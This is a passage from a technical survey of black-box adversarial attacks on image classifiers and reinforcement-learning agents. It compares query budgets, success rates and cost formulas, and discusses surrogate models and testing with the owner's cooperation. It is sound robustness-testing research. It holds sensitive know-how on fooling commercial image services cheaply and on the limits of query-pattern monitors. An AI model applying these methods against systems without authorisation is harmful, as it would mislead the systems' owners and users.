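| B | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, DenseNet-121, targeted | L-infinity, 0.2 | 1,000 / 5,000 | 18.3% / 35.5% |
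| B | GuidedRay | same | same | same | 24.6% / 40.2% |
| C | HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, targeted | L-infinity, 0.03 | 1,000 / 5,000 | 8.7% / 51.8% |
| C | RayS | same | same | same | 14.1% / 38.9% |
| C | GuidedRay | same | same | same | 31.3% / 81.0% |
| D | Sign-OPT | ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14, untargeted | L2, typical change of 0.032 per value | 2,000 / 10,000 | 15.2% / 19.4% |
| D | ARS-OPT | same | same | same | 16.2% / 30.7% |
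| D | PARS-OPT, two surrogates | same | same | same | 48.7% / 78.8% |

HopSkipJump's results depended heavily on the set-up. With 5,000 queries, it did worst in set A, although that was its only untargeted test. The limit in set B is four times as large as in set A, and the CIFAR-10 images in set C have 3,072 values instead of about 150,000. Small differences within set A, such as the drop in HopSkipJump's success rate from 23% with 3,000 queries to 21% with 5,000, may be due to chance because each rate comes from only 200 images.

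The drop from 1.2 million queries to 50 also overstates the progress. The Boundary Attack ran until its perturbation had an L2 norm of about 0.12, whereas a DPAttack perturbation that changes every value by 0.05 has an L2 norm of 19.4. DPAttack's starting directions already reached the boundary at a median L-infinity distance of 0.069, so many images needed little further search.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

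HopSkipJump uses most of its queries for random probes to estimate the boundary's normal. The number of probes needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of values in the image.

Suppose the boundary is flat near the current point, with unit normal $n$. HopSkipJump's simple estimate averages $B$ random unit vectors $u_b$, after reversing those that lead back to the original label. Each vector therefore contributes $|n^\top u_b|$ along the normal. In $d$ dimensions, one component of a random unit vector roughly follows a bell curve with variance $1/d$, so the useful part of the estimate, its component along the normal, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ on average.

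The rest of each probe is perpendicular to the normal and has a length close to 1. These parts point in random directions and mostly cancel, so their average has a typical length of $1/\sqrt B$. This is the error. The squared useful part divided by the squared error is

$$r=\frac{2/(\pi d)}{1/B}=\frac{2B}{\pi d}$$

and, because the two parts are perpendicular, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is about

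$$\cos\approx\sqrt{\frac{r}{1+r}}$$

A cosine of 0.5 requires $r=1/3$, or $B=\pi d/6$ probes. That is about 3,700 probes for one 84 × 84 game frame and 79,000 for a 224 × 224 colour image. A cosine of 0.9 requires about 13 times as many, or roughly 47,000 for the game frame and 1 million for the colour image.

When the cosine is small, doubling it takes four times as many probes. Doubling the width and height of the image also quadruples the number of probes needed for the same cosine.

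Scores would give a better gradient estimate than labels from the same number of queries. With 14,112 queries, a tester who reads scores can measure the whole gradient for a game frame by finite differences, whereas labels give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.75.

Perpendicular probes do somewhat better than independent ones because they don't repeat each other. For $q$ of them, the expected squared cosine is $\big(\tfrac2\pi(q-1)+1\big)/d$. Xu and colleagues also use this fraction to rescale ARS-OPT's gradient estimates. By this formula, a cosine of 0.5 takes about 2,800 probes for the game frame and 59,000 for the colour image, a quarter fewer than with independent probes. The number of probes still grows in proportion to $d$.

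Both formulas assume a flat boundary, a starting point exactly on it and labels without errors. On a real target, the same number of probes will usually give a worse estimate.

### Making do with weak estimates

Practical attacks work with a much lower cosine than 0.5. HopSkipJump increases its number of probes only with the square root of the round number. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to targets with random outputs, describes the same rule. At this rate, a budget of 10,000 queries lasts about 26 rounds on a 224 × 224 colour image. Binary search takes about 26 queries per round, and probes take nearly all the rest. Even in the last round, the cosine is below 0.05.

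Such estimates can still work because the early rounds have so much room for improvement. Suppose that the nearest point on a flat boundary is at distance 1 and the current perturbation has length 10. Its part along the normal is 1, and its part parallel to the boundary is 9.95. The attack takes a step of length 5 in a direction whose cosine with the normal is 0.05:

1. The part along the normal grows by 5 × 0.05, from 1 to 1.25.
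2. The rest of the step is almost all random error. In a high-dimensional space it is nearly perpendicular to the existing perturbation, so the parallel part grows only from 9.95 to about 11.1.
3. Binary search towards the original divides both parts by 1.25 to return to the boundary. They become 1 and 8.9, and the perturbation now has length 9.0.

A very poor estimate has cut the distance by 10%. Later, when the perturbation has length 1.4, the best step with the same cosine cuts it only to 1.399. Getting close to the minimum therefore takes much better estimates and many more queries than reaching a moderate perturbation limit.

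Combining many labels also works far better than guessing a direction at random. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, only about one random direction in 70 million has a cosine above 0.1 with the normal. The average of 49 labelled probes typically reaches that cosine.

#### Fewer dimensions

A tester can also draw the probes from a subspace with fewer dimensions. Xu and colleagues used one with 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions for photographs with 268,203 values. With 200 probes, the formula for perpendicular probes gives a cosine of about 0.12 between the estimated gradient and the part of the true gradient inside the subspace, compared with 0.02 when the probes come from the full space. The subspace therefore helps if that part has more than about 19% of the true gradient's length.

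On Inception-v4, the subspace reduced ARS-OPT's mean untargeted perturbation after 4,000 queries from 24.2 to 10.4. Without it, the attack took nearly 10,000 queries to reach 10.4.

Using the subspace doesn't always help when the attack already uses surrogates. With two surrogates and 2,000 queries, it increased the mean perturbation from 9.9 to 20.5. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, it reduced the mean from 12.3 to 8.3. A tester with good surrogates should try the attack with and without the subspace on a few inputs before choosing.

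#### Cheaper comparisons

An attack that searches over directions can save queries by measuring the distance to the boundary less precisely. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, point out that the directions tried early usually reach the boundary far outside the perturbation limit, so their exact distances don't matter. RayS measures distances to within about 0.001. If the search starts from a range of 1, this takes ten halvings per direction, so comparing two directions takes about 20 queries.

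ADBA instead tests both directions at the same radius, changing the radius until only one direction gives a wrong label. In a variant of the attack, the radius is the median of the expected boundary distances. If the two distances are independent, each has an even chance of being below the median, so the test separates them half the time. When it doesn't, the attack picks a new radius from the half of the range that remains. The comparison then takes an average of two tests of two queries each, which matches the average of four queries that Wang and colleagues report.

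The saving matters most when few queries are allowed. In set A, ADBA fooled the target on 49.5% of images with 100 queries, compared with 25.0% for RayS. With 1,000 queries, the rates were 93.5% and 89.5%. On an ImageNet network trained to resist perturbations, ADBA led by only half a percentage point after 1,000 queries.

The final direction doesn't need to be accurate in every component either. Liu and colleagues cite experiments with the score-based attack SignHunter, in which getting the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient components was enough for success rates above 70%.

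### Proved lower bounds

These results show how many queries particular attacks use, but a better attack might need fewer. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves lower bounds on the number of queries any attack needs against certain classifiers.

In one theoretical setting, the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the input distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. The attacker sends some queries and then must produce a single perturbation rule that specifies how to change every possible input. The rule must cause at least half of the errors that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause.

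Their general bound follows from counting the possible replies. With two labels, $q$ queries have at most $2^q$ different sequences of replies, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Suppose that no single rule works on more than a fraction $p$ of the classifiers that training could have produced. Together, the rules then work on at most a fraction $2^q p$. If the attacker may fail with probability $\kappa$, this fraction must be at least $1-\kappa$, so

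$$q\ge\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

If the best single rule works on one classifier in a million and $\kappa=0.01$, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound is large only when training could produce very many classifiers that need different rules.

Nearest-neighbour classification gives each input the label of the closest training example, so each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby examples and reveals almost nothing about distant stretches. For a two-dimensional task in which the two classes lie on parallel lines, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples. They also state a bound proportional to $d$ for quadratic neural networks on another artificial task.

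These bounds don't apply directly to the attacks in the table. They give queries per classifier, whereas the figures for boundary search are queries per input, and finding one perturbation may be much easier than finding a rule for all inputs. The tasks are also artificial. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that linear classifiers and neural networks may be far less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers against an attacker with few queries.

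### How reported counts mislead

Query counts vary so much between images that the mean can be many times the median. Liu and colleagues used DPAttack against a large CLIP model on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, with up to 40,000 queries per image. The attack succeeded on every image, with a median of 103 queries and a mean of 1,555. A tester who used the median to estimate the total for 1,000 such images would plan for about 100,000 queries but need about 1.6 million.

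The mean also depends on the query budget. In the same test, the mean was only 22 queries when the budget was 50, because the harder images counted as failures. Raising the budget increased the mean about 70-fold, although the attack's method hadn't changed.

#### Failures left out

Studies often average only over successful attacks, which can make a poor attack look cheap. In set A with a budget of 5,000, HopSkipJump's mean was 210 queries and RayS's was 522, but HopSkipJump failed on 79% of images and RayS on none. Let $s$ be the success rate, $m$ the mean number of queries per success and $K$ the budget. If every failed run uses the whole budget, the total cost per success is

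$$m+K\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

This gives about 19,000 queries for HopSkipJump and 522 for RayS.

In set C, successful attacks averaged 1,664 queries with RayS and 1,628 with GuidedRay. Including queries spent on failed attacks, RayS used about 9,500 queries per success and GuidedRay about 2,800.

Yuan and colleagues also report how many queries each attack needs to succeed on a fixed share of all images. In set B, GuidedRay reached 20% success after 641 queries and 30% after 1,647. HopSkipJump needed 1,557 and 4,043. This measure includes images on which the attack fails, and it doesn't depend on the query budget as long as the budget is large enough for the attack to reach the chosen share.

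#### Different goals

Targeted attacks need several times as many queries as untargeted ones, so an untargeted query count is a poor basis for planning a targeted test. In the tests by Xu and colleagues on Inception-v4, HopSkipJump's mean targeted perturbation after 20,000 queries was 19.5, larger than its mean untargeted perturbation after 6,000. QEBA's mean targeted perturbation was 9.3 after 20,000 queries, compared with 8.1 after 4,000 queries in the untargeted test.

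#### Start-up queries

Some attacks use queries before the search begins, and studies don't always count them. One version of DPAttack chooses its block size separately for each image. This takes about 15 queries on an ordinary network and 25 on one trained to resist perturbations, so this version can't succeed with a budget of ten queries.

Another version uses one fixed block size and fooled ResNet-50 on 20.5% of images within five queries. Liu and colleagues chose the block size that gave the best average success rate, and the five queries don't include the runs needed to find it. A tester with a new target would have to run more queries to tune the block size or accept a less suitable one.

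Preparing the images can also use queries. Many studies attack only images that the target model labels correctly, and checking this takes one query per image. A targeted attack that starts from an image with the desired label also needs a query to confirm that label.

### When a surrogate costs less

If training a surrogate takes $Q$ queries and boundary search takes $q$ queries per input, the surrogate needs fewer queries in total for more than $Q/q$ inputs, provided that its perturbations transfer. The largest surrogates that Papernot and colleagues trained on digits took 6,400 queries. If boundary search took 200 queries per input, it would reach that total after 32 inputs.

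In practice, only some perturbations transfer. Suppose that a fraction $T$ of them do, and the tester runs boundary search on the inputs where transfer fails. For $N$ inputs, this costs

$$Q+N+(1-T)Nq$$

queries, where the $N$ in the middle pays for trying each transferred perturbation once. Searching on every input costs $Nq$. The surrogate is therefore worthwhile when

$$N>\frac{Q}{Tq-1}$$

With $Q=6{,}400$, $q=200$ and $T=0.25$, the surrogate breaks even at 131 inputs instead of 32. If $Tq$ is below 1, it never saves more queries than it uses. This can happen when search needs very few queries, such as 20 per input with a transfer rate below 5%.

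The formula assumes that the remaining inputs are no harder to search than the others. If they are harder, the surrogate saves fewer queries than the formula predicts.

The value of $q$ should be a mean that includes failures. With DPAttack's mean of 1,555 queries on the CLIP model, a surrogate that took 6,400 queries to build would break even after about 5 inputs if all its perturbations transferred. Using the median of 103 queries would wrongly put the break-even point at 63 inputs.

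The number of queries needed to train a useful surrogate is also uncertain for photographs. Brendel and colleagues noted that training one on artificial images labelled by the target had worked on digits but was unproven on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If a public network already does the target's task, $Q$ can be zero, and the tester loses little by trying that network first.

### Money, time and query logs

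Many commercial services charge for each query, so the cost of a test is the price multiplied by the number of queries, including failures. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, running the Boundary Attack for 1.2 million queries would cost $1,200 per photograph. DPAttack's mean of 180 queries on ResNet-50 would cost 18 cents.

Query prices also limit the published evidence, and they led Liu and colleagues to compare DPAttack only with ADBA on four commercial image-labelling services. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the version of DPAttack that chooses its block size for each image succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, and averaged about 20 queries per success. ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83% and averaged 26 to 105 queries. If choosing the block size took about 15 queries, as it did on the ordinary networks, DPAttack used most of its queries before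 the search began.

Rate limits set a minimum time for an attack that needs many queries. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours, and 10,000 take less than six minutes. A test of 1,000 images with 10,000 queries each would take almost four days.

The delay before each reply can matter more than the rate limit. In the Boundary Attack, each query depends on the previous reply, so the tester has to send queries one at a time. If a reply takes a tenth of a second, 1.2 million queries take 33 hours. HopSkipJump can send all the probes of a round together because they don't depend on each other's results. Only the binary search and the choice of step length have to wait for each reply.

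The tester should keep a log of every input, reply and random seed, including those from tuning and failed runs. For an attack that doesn't adapt to its budget, the log of one long run shows how often it would have succeeded with any smaller budget, without more queries. The owner's log gives an independent count of the queries. It will also contain thousands of nearly identical images, so the owner should know in advance which account the tester will use and when. Monitors designed to detect repeated similar queries have had mixed success.

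## Why continuous querying is impractical against a running agent

A game or road scene, unlike a photograph, changes while a tester searches for the nearest decision boundary. Zhao and colleagues state that continuous querying is infeasible in reinforcement learning and give this as their first reason for using a surrogate, but they offer no calculation or experiment to support it. The claim holds for an outsider querying a live agent, but it is largely wrong for a tester who can pause the agent and its environment.

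### The time between decisions

Atari games run at 60 frames a second. In the usual set-up, the agent chooses an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, which leaves 67 milliseconds per decision. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* sets a limit of 27,000 steps in 30 minutes, which is the same rate. If a query takes 1 millisecond, the tester can make 66 queries before the next decision. A boundary search of 10,000 queries would take 10 seconds, during which the agent makes 150 decisions.

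*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* counts an attack as too slow for real time if it takes longer than the average gap between two observations. *ROOM* (2022) criticises iterative attacks for assuming that the attacker has unlimited time once the input arrives. Even 1 millisecond per query is optimistic for an agent on a remote server, and if a reply takes a tenth of a second, not even one query fits into the gap between observations.

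The time limit rules out a long search for the smallest perturbation, but 66 queries are enough for some attacks. With 50 queries per image and an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on the perturbation, DPAttack fooled an image classifier on about half of the photographs.

A tester with extra hardware and many copies of the agent could also shorten the search by running all of HopSkipJump's random probes in a round at once. On an 84 × 84 frame, 10,000 queries cover about 26 rounds. Each round also needs about 20 binary-search queries, which must run one after another, so the whole search takes as long as roughly 570 single queries. Testing 1,000 points along the line at once would replace the 20 binary-search queries with two batches and cut the total to about 100 batches. If a batch takes 1 millisecond, the search would take about 100 milliseconds, not far above the 67 available. This only works for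 a tester who already has copies of the agent.

Some agents decide much more slowly. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of agents that recommend treatment for patients with sepsis or HIV, where time may pass between the observation and the action. If an agent made one recommendation an hour, an attacker sending 1,000 queries a second would have time for 3.6 million queries between recommendations.

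### Probing the agent while it acts

A tester without a separate copy of the agent can query it only by perturbing its observations and watching its actions. The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study has this same access. Each decision gives one response, so at 15 decisions a second, collecting 10,000 responses takes about 11 minutes of play.

Boundary search assumes that all its queries concern one input, but a running agent's observation changes between queries, so each reply concerns a different input. The game may also end before the search does. Breakout games in Qu and colleagues' tests averaged 535 frames, so if each frame is one decision, the search would take almost 19 games. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* points out that iterative attacks have to reset the environment to try several perturbations on the same state. A tester can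 do this in a simulator but not in traffic.

The agent's memory also causes error. Each probe stays in a four-frame stack for the next three decisions, so earlier probes affect the agent's replies to later ones even if the scene doesn't change.

Suppose an agent moves left when the brightness of one pixel, averaged over the last four frames, exceeds 0.5. The pixel has stayed at 0.4 so far. To make the agent move left at once, the tester has to raise the newest value above 0.8, because three values of 0.4 and one of 0.8 average exactly 0.5. A binary search between 0.4 and 1 on the live agent goes like this:

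| Probe | Three older frames | Average | Does the agent move left? | Would it with the original memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.400 | 0.475 | No | No |
| 0.850 | 0.700, 0.400, 0.400 | 0.588 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.775 | 0.850, 0.700, 0.400 | 0.681 | Yes | No |
| 0.738 | 0.775, 0.850, 0.700 | 0.766 | Yes | No |

The search converges to 0.7 and returns a perturbation of 0.3, but the true minimum is 0.4. A recurrent agent, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step, can retain traces of a probe for much longer than three decisions.

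Each probe also makes the agent act. Many probes in a boundary search produce a wrong action, which may lose a point in Pong or damage a robot. If the return then falls, the tester can't tell whether the small perturbation at the end of the search caused the drop or the large ones along the way did.

### A new search for every decision

Even if the game waits for the tester, attacking a whole episode takes many searches. Zhao and colleagues point out that a test of an image classifier may use only a thousand inputs, while a single game can contain thousands of decisions, so they left out the Carlini and Wagner attack, which needs many iterations per input.

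If boundary search needs 10,000 queries per input and each query takes 1 millisecond, attacking a thousand photographs takes 2.8 hours. Attacking every decision in an Atari game of the maximum length, 27,000 decisions, takes 270 million queries, or 75 hours. Zhao and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs, and 20 games of that length would take about two months.

A tester doesn't have to attack every decision. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Lin and colleagues that perturbed only a quarter of the steps and lowered the return as much as perturbing all of them. Neighbouring frames also look alike, so a perturbation that works on one may work on the next.

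### Agents without a query interface

Some attackers can't send the agent inputs of their choosing. Zhao and colleagues imagine an observer who watches an enemy aircraft manoeuvre and tries to predict its next move. The observer can record the aircraft's behaviour but can't feed its controller a picture to see how it responds. Pan, Cao and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, likewise warn that attackers sometimes can't access an agent's policy or training environment. They note that finite-difference attacks still need queries at test time.

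In other cases, queries are easy to make, such as when a company ships an executable copy of its agent to customers or offers the agent as an online service, two examples that Xiao and colleagues give. A customer with the executable can query it as often as the hardware allows without interacting with an agent in live use.

### Random and continuous actions

Boundary search also needs a stable label for each input, but a randomised policy draws each action from a probability distribution, so the same observation can lead to different actions. Near the boundary between two actions, their probabilities are almost equal, so a single reply reveals little about which is more likely. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the tester needs about 10,000 replies to the same input for the gap to reach two standard errors. At 60% and 40%, about 100 are enough.

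A tester who can read the policy's action probabilities, or make it always take its most likely action, avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues attacked agents with random exploration switched off. Qu and colleagues prove that their attack always changes the action when it reports success, but the proof covers only policies that take the most likely action.

For an agent that outputs a steering angle or a motor force, the tester has to create a boundary by choosing a threshold $\tau$:

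$$\phi(x')=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } |\pi(x')-\pi(x)|>\tau\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the action without a perturbation. The size of the smallest perturbation depends on the threshold, so a size reported for such an agent is hard to interpret without it. If the best perturbation shifts the steering by 0.1 per unit of L2 norm, the smallest perturbation has a norm of 1 at a threshold of 0.1 and a norm of 5 at a threshold of 0.5.

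For a targeted attack, the tester can choose an interval instead. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEBA* with simulated robots whose actions have several components, each between −1 and 1. An attack on a robot modelled on a running cheetah succeeded if the fourth of its six action components fell between 0.3 and 0.5.

The numbers in the action can often serve as scores, so the tester doesn't need a boundary. Xiao and colleagues pick a bad action and measure the squared distance between it and the agent's actual action. A score-based attack can then reduce this distance step by step.

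### When the simulator waits

A simulator that waits for the tester removes most of these obstacles. In the *SEBA* tests, Huang and colleagues ran two score-based attacks, SimBA and Square Attack, at every step against agents that control simulated bodies from 84 × 84 colour images. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255. The attacks queried the policy but used no extra steps in the environment, so the probes never moved the body. The table gives the average return over ten random seeds:

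| Task | No attack | PGD with the agent's weights | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 52 | 183 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 69 | 752 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 33 | 258 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 3 | 871 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 5 | 652 |
| Queries per step | 0 | 20 | 400 | 202 |

SimBA lowered the return more than PGD on four of the five tasks, although PGD used the agent's weights. On Hopper Stand the two were too close to separate. A white-box attacker could also run SimBA, so the results show only that PGD, as the team ran it, was not the strongest possible white-box attack on these agents. They don't show that scores are more useful than gradients.

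Square Attack had no measurable effect on Reacher Hard and only a modest one on Walker Walk. It had beaten SimBA on all three image classifiers that Krone and colleagues tested. Square Attack used about half as many queries as SimBA against the agents, which may partly explain why SimBA did better there, but the best attack on classifiers may not be the best on agents.

At 1 millisecond per query, SimBA would need 0.4 seconds per decision and Square Attack 0.2 seconds. Agents in an Atari game make decisions about six times faster than SimBA could attack them and three times faster than Square Attack could, so neither method could keep up in real time. If a simulator paused for the queries, SimBA would finish a 1,000-decision episode in less than seven minutes. The returns therefore show how easily small changes mislead these agents, but not what an outsider could do to them in real time.

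### Finite differences with fewer queries

Xiao and colleagues also queried the agent at every frame, but to estimate gradients. They compared full finite differences with their sampling method, which concentrates on pixels with large gradients. Each extra round of sampling finds more of these pixels but requires more queries.

In one experiment, researchers attacked a DQN agent in TORCS, a driving simulator, and measured its return over the first 500 frames. Without an attack, the return was 571.

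| Attack | Queries per frame | Return, L-infinity limit 0.05 | Return, L-infinity limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| Sampling, 20 rounds | about 2,040 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
| Sampling, 40 rounds | about 3,530 | 43.2 | 18.9 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 0 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| FGSM with the agent's weights | 1, with a gradient | 5.8 | 5.9 |

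A rough gradient from 1,230 queries did nearly as well as the full estimate under the larger perturbation limit but much worse under the smaller one, so the number of queries a tester needs depends on the limit. The surrogate did about as well as 40 rounds of sampling and needed no queries to the target, but it had an advantage because the team trained it in the same environment and with the same algorithm as the target.

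Even 1,230 queries take more than a second at 1 millisecond each. Xiao and colleagues rate full finite differences as too slow for real-time use and the sampling method as slow.

#### Reusing one perturbation

To save more queries, they estimated the gradient on each of the first ten frames, averaged the results, and added the same perturbation to every later frame. With full finite differences, this takes 141,120 queries, while a new estimate for each of 500 frames would take 7.1 million. With the limit of 0.05, the reused perturbation cut the return to 9.4, slightly lower than the 11.9 from separate estimates. A random perturbation applied in the same way left the return at 582, so the direction mattered.

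The team also combined reuse with sampling. From the first 60 frames they chose the 12 on which the agent's estimated values for its actions varied most, since a wrong action there should lose the most reward. The return fell to 28.7 with 100 rounds of sampling per frame (about 71,000 queries in total), but only to 492 with ten rounds (about 15,000 queries).

Reuse was less reliable on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner. With a limit of 0.005, the reused perturbation did not change the return of about 8,260, while separate finite-difference estimates cut it to 6,174. With a limit of 0.01, reuse worked almost as well, cutting the return to 1,498, compared with 1,274 for separate estimates.

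This approach needs 141,120 queries to compute the perturbation, which take more than two minutes at 1 millisecond each. Xiao and colleagues rate it as fast enough for real time, which is true once the perturbation exists. To compute it, the attacker needs either a copy of the policy to query in advance or an agent that keeps running long after the first frames.

The same study applied the method to a small toy robot that steers by its camera. The team used queries to design a pattern, then printed it and placed it in the robot's view. Once the pattern was in place, the attack needed no further queries. With the pattern straight ahead, the attack succeeded at 50% of the viewing angles, compared with 55% for a version that used the weights of the robot's neural network. In four other positions, the rate was 29% to 38%.

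### A few pixels in a few frames

Qu and colleagues reduced the cost by changing only a few pixels and attacking only some frames. Their attack reads the policy's action probabilities and looks for a perturbation that maximises

$$\max_{j\neq o}\pi_j(s_t+\delta_t)-\pi_o(s_t+\delta_t)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the probability of action $j$ and $o$ is the action that the policy prefers without a perturbation. This is the margin from score-based attacks with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the preferred action has changed.

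A genetic algorithm searches for the perturbation. It maintains ten candidates, each a list of pixel positions and brightness changes. In each generation, it keeps the best two and produces new ones by combining and randomly altering candidates. It stops once the value is positive or after 400 evaluations.

The attack chooses frames by measuring how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the actions. In Pong, the probabilities are nearly even while the ball is far away and much less even when the ball is close to the paddle. The attack perturbs only the frames with uneven probabilities, because a wrong action in those frames is more likely to lose points.

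On Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames cut a DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7. The searches took at most 2,400 evaluations, plus one query per frame to decide when to attack. Attacking all 535 frames could have taken up to 214,000 evaluations. An agent trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, required attacks on 27 frames for a large drop in return. Each changed pixel could take any brightness from black to white, so the results don't show how the agents would respond to changes under a small L-infinity limit.

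A single search can still take 0.4 seconds at 1 millisecond per query, which is too slow for live Atari play. Qu and colleagues found that the search was often faster when they added the best perturbation from the previous attacked frame to the starting candidates. Sometimes that perturbation worked without any search. They tested this on four random frames per game, so the result shows that a real-time attack is possible on some frames, but not how often.

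### Why not search on a copy?

Zhao and colleagues' second reason for avoiding boundary search is stronger than their first. Once a tester has trained a surrogate, computing its gradients takes much less work than boundary search, even though the tester can pause the surrogate and query it without limit.

Schott and colleagues report that FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass, PGD needs tens to hundreds of each, and decision-based attacks need hundreds to thousands of queries. Suppose a forward pass takes 1 millisecond and a backward pass takes 2. FGSM then takes 3 milliseconds and PGD with 20 steps takes 60, so both fit between two Atari decisions, but a boundary search of 10,000 queries takes 10 seconds.

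Boundary search is good at finding very small perturbations, but this helps little on a surrogate. The smallest perturbation only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, and it may not cross the target's, which is in a slightly different place. A larger perturbation within the allowed size is more likely to cross both. Zhao and colleagues add that a smaller perturbation doesn't necessarily lead to a lower return.

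The exception is a surrogate whose gradients are useless, like those of the distilled networks, because a search that uses only labels can still find its boundary. But the tester controls the surrogate, so training another one is usually better.

### Access and computation

Most of the obstacles to querying an agent come from limited access, and an owner who has agreed to the test can remove them:

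| Obstacle | Main cause | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time between decisions | Computation during live operation | Pausing the environment, or a shorter search |
| The state moves on | Access | Saving the state, or querying the policy on a stored observation |
| Probes alter the agent's memory | Access | Restoring the memory before each query |
| The agent carries out each probe's action | Access | Querying the policy without passing its actions to the machine |
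| Every decision needs a new search | Computation | Attacking fewer decisions, or reusing perturbations |
| No query interface | Access | A copy of the policy from the owner, or a surrogate |
| Random actions | Access | Reading the probabilities, or making the policy take its most likely action |
| Continuous actions | No natural label | Choosing a threshold, or using the action's numbers as scores |

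The tester should therefore ask the owner for a version of the policy that takes an observation and a memory state and returns an action without carrying it out. The remaining limit is computation time. At 1 millisecond per query, a 12-hour run allows 43 million queries. If each episode has 1,000 decisions, that is enough for 108 episodes at SimBA's 400 queries per decision, but only four at 10,000 queries per decision.

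## Testing an agent without querying it at every step

A tester who can't search while the agent is playing can do most of the work before the run. The preparation depends on what the tester has access to:

| What the tester has | What the tester prepares | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's environment, or a close match | Another agent for the same task | None |
| Recordings of the agent | A network that predicts the agent's actions | None |
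| A copy of the agent and a simulator to run it in | A network that produces perturbations | Hundreds of thousands, all before the run |

During the run, the tester computes each perturbation on these networks, and the target receives only its normal stream of observations.

### Training another agent in the same environment

If the tester can run the agent's environment, the surrogate can be a second agent:

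1. Train one or more agents on the target's task.
2. During the test, pass each observation to the surrogate agent and note the action it rates highest.
3. Run FGSM on the surrogate, with that action as the label.
4. Add the perturbation to the observation that the target receives, and record the target's action and return.

This might not have worked, because an agent's training data depend on its own actions. Two image classifiers can train on the same photographs, but two agents that start from different random weights see different frames and may learn to play differently.

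In 2017, Huang and colleagues tested attacks built on surrogate agents in four Atari games, using three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents and kept up to three of those that scored within 80% of the best. They used each surrogate to attack every suitable target and averaged the target's return over ten episodes. Perturbations from a surrogate trained with the target's algorithm lowered the return less than white-box FGSM did. When the algorithms differed, the return fell even less, but the drop was still significant in most games, especially with larger perturbations.

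The algorithm mattered much less when the team limited the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. This limit allows large changes to a few pixels. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and 28,224 input values, the changes can total about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In one Pong frame, the white-box version of the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. A fake ball could mislead any agent that tracks the ball, which may be why these perturbations transferred so well.

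The attack perturbed all four frames in the stack, including those already in the agent's memory. A tester who can alter only the newest frame may see smaller drops in performance.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, measured transfer on single decisions. They took 100 random observations from the training memory of a DQN agent that played Pong and perturbed them to change its action. More than 70% of the successful perturbations also affected a second DQN, which had a similar architecture and had trained on the first agent's stored experience. An outsider wouldn't have that experience, so their transfer rate would probably be lower.

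The full attack targets an agent that is still learning. The attacker first trains a policy that earns reward for losing, then perturbs each frame until a replica of the learner selects the action that policy would take. The learner's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed learner and stayed there. Because the attack was tested during training, the result doesn't show how a finished agent would respond.

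The study's training times suggest how long a surrogate agent might take to train. Its Pong agent trained for about 16 hours on a cloud machine with a graphics processor before it won 51% of its games, and for two weeks before it won more than 80%. To train a surrogate, the tester also needs to know the task's reward. Behzadan and Munir suggest estimating an unknown reward from the target's behaviour, but this adds another source of error.

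#### Attackers who see only some of the signals

An agent and its environment exchange observations, actions and rewards. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered attackers who can't run the environment and can read only some of these signals. They still assumed that the attacker could alter the observations. For each case, they trained a network on a related prediction task and used its gradients in place of a surrogate agent's:

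| Signals the attacker reads | What the network predicts | Effect on the target's return |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The next frame | Usually weaker than a surrogate agent, but similar in Breakout |
| Observations and rewards | The reward still to come | Usually needed larger perturbations |
| Observations and actions | The target's action | Similar to a surrogate agent in all four games |

When the surrogate network predicts frames rather than actions, the attack perturbs the current frame to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The same perturbation can also mislead the agent, because the agent's next move shows up in the next frame. To predict where the paddle in Breakout will be, the network has to learn which parts of the picture the agent responds to. In Pong, the opponent's paddle also moves, so more of what the network learns is irrelevant to the target agent.

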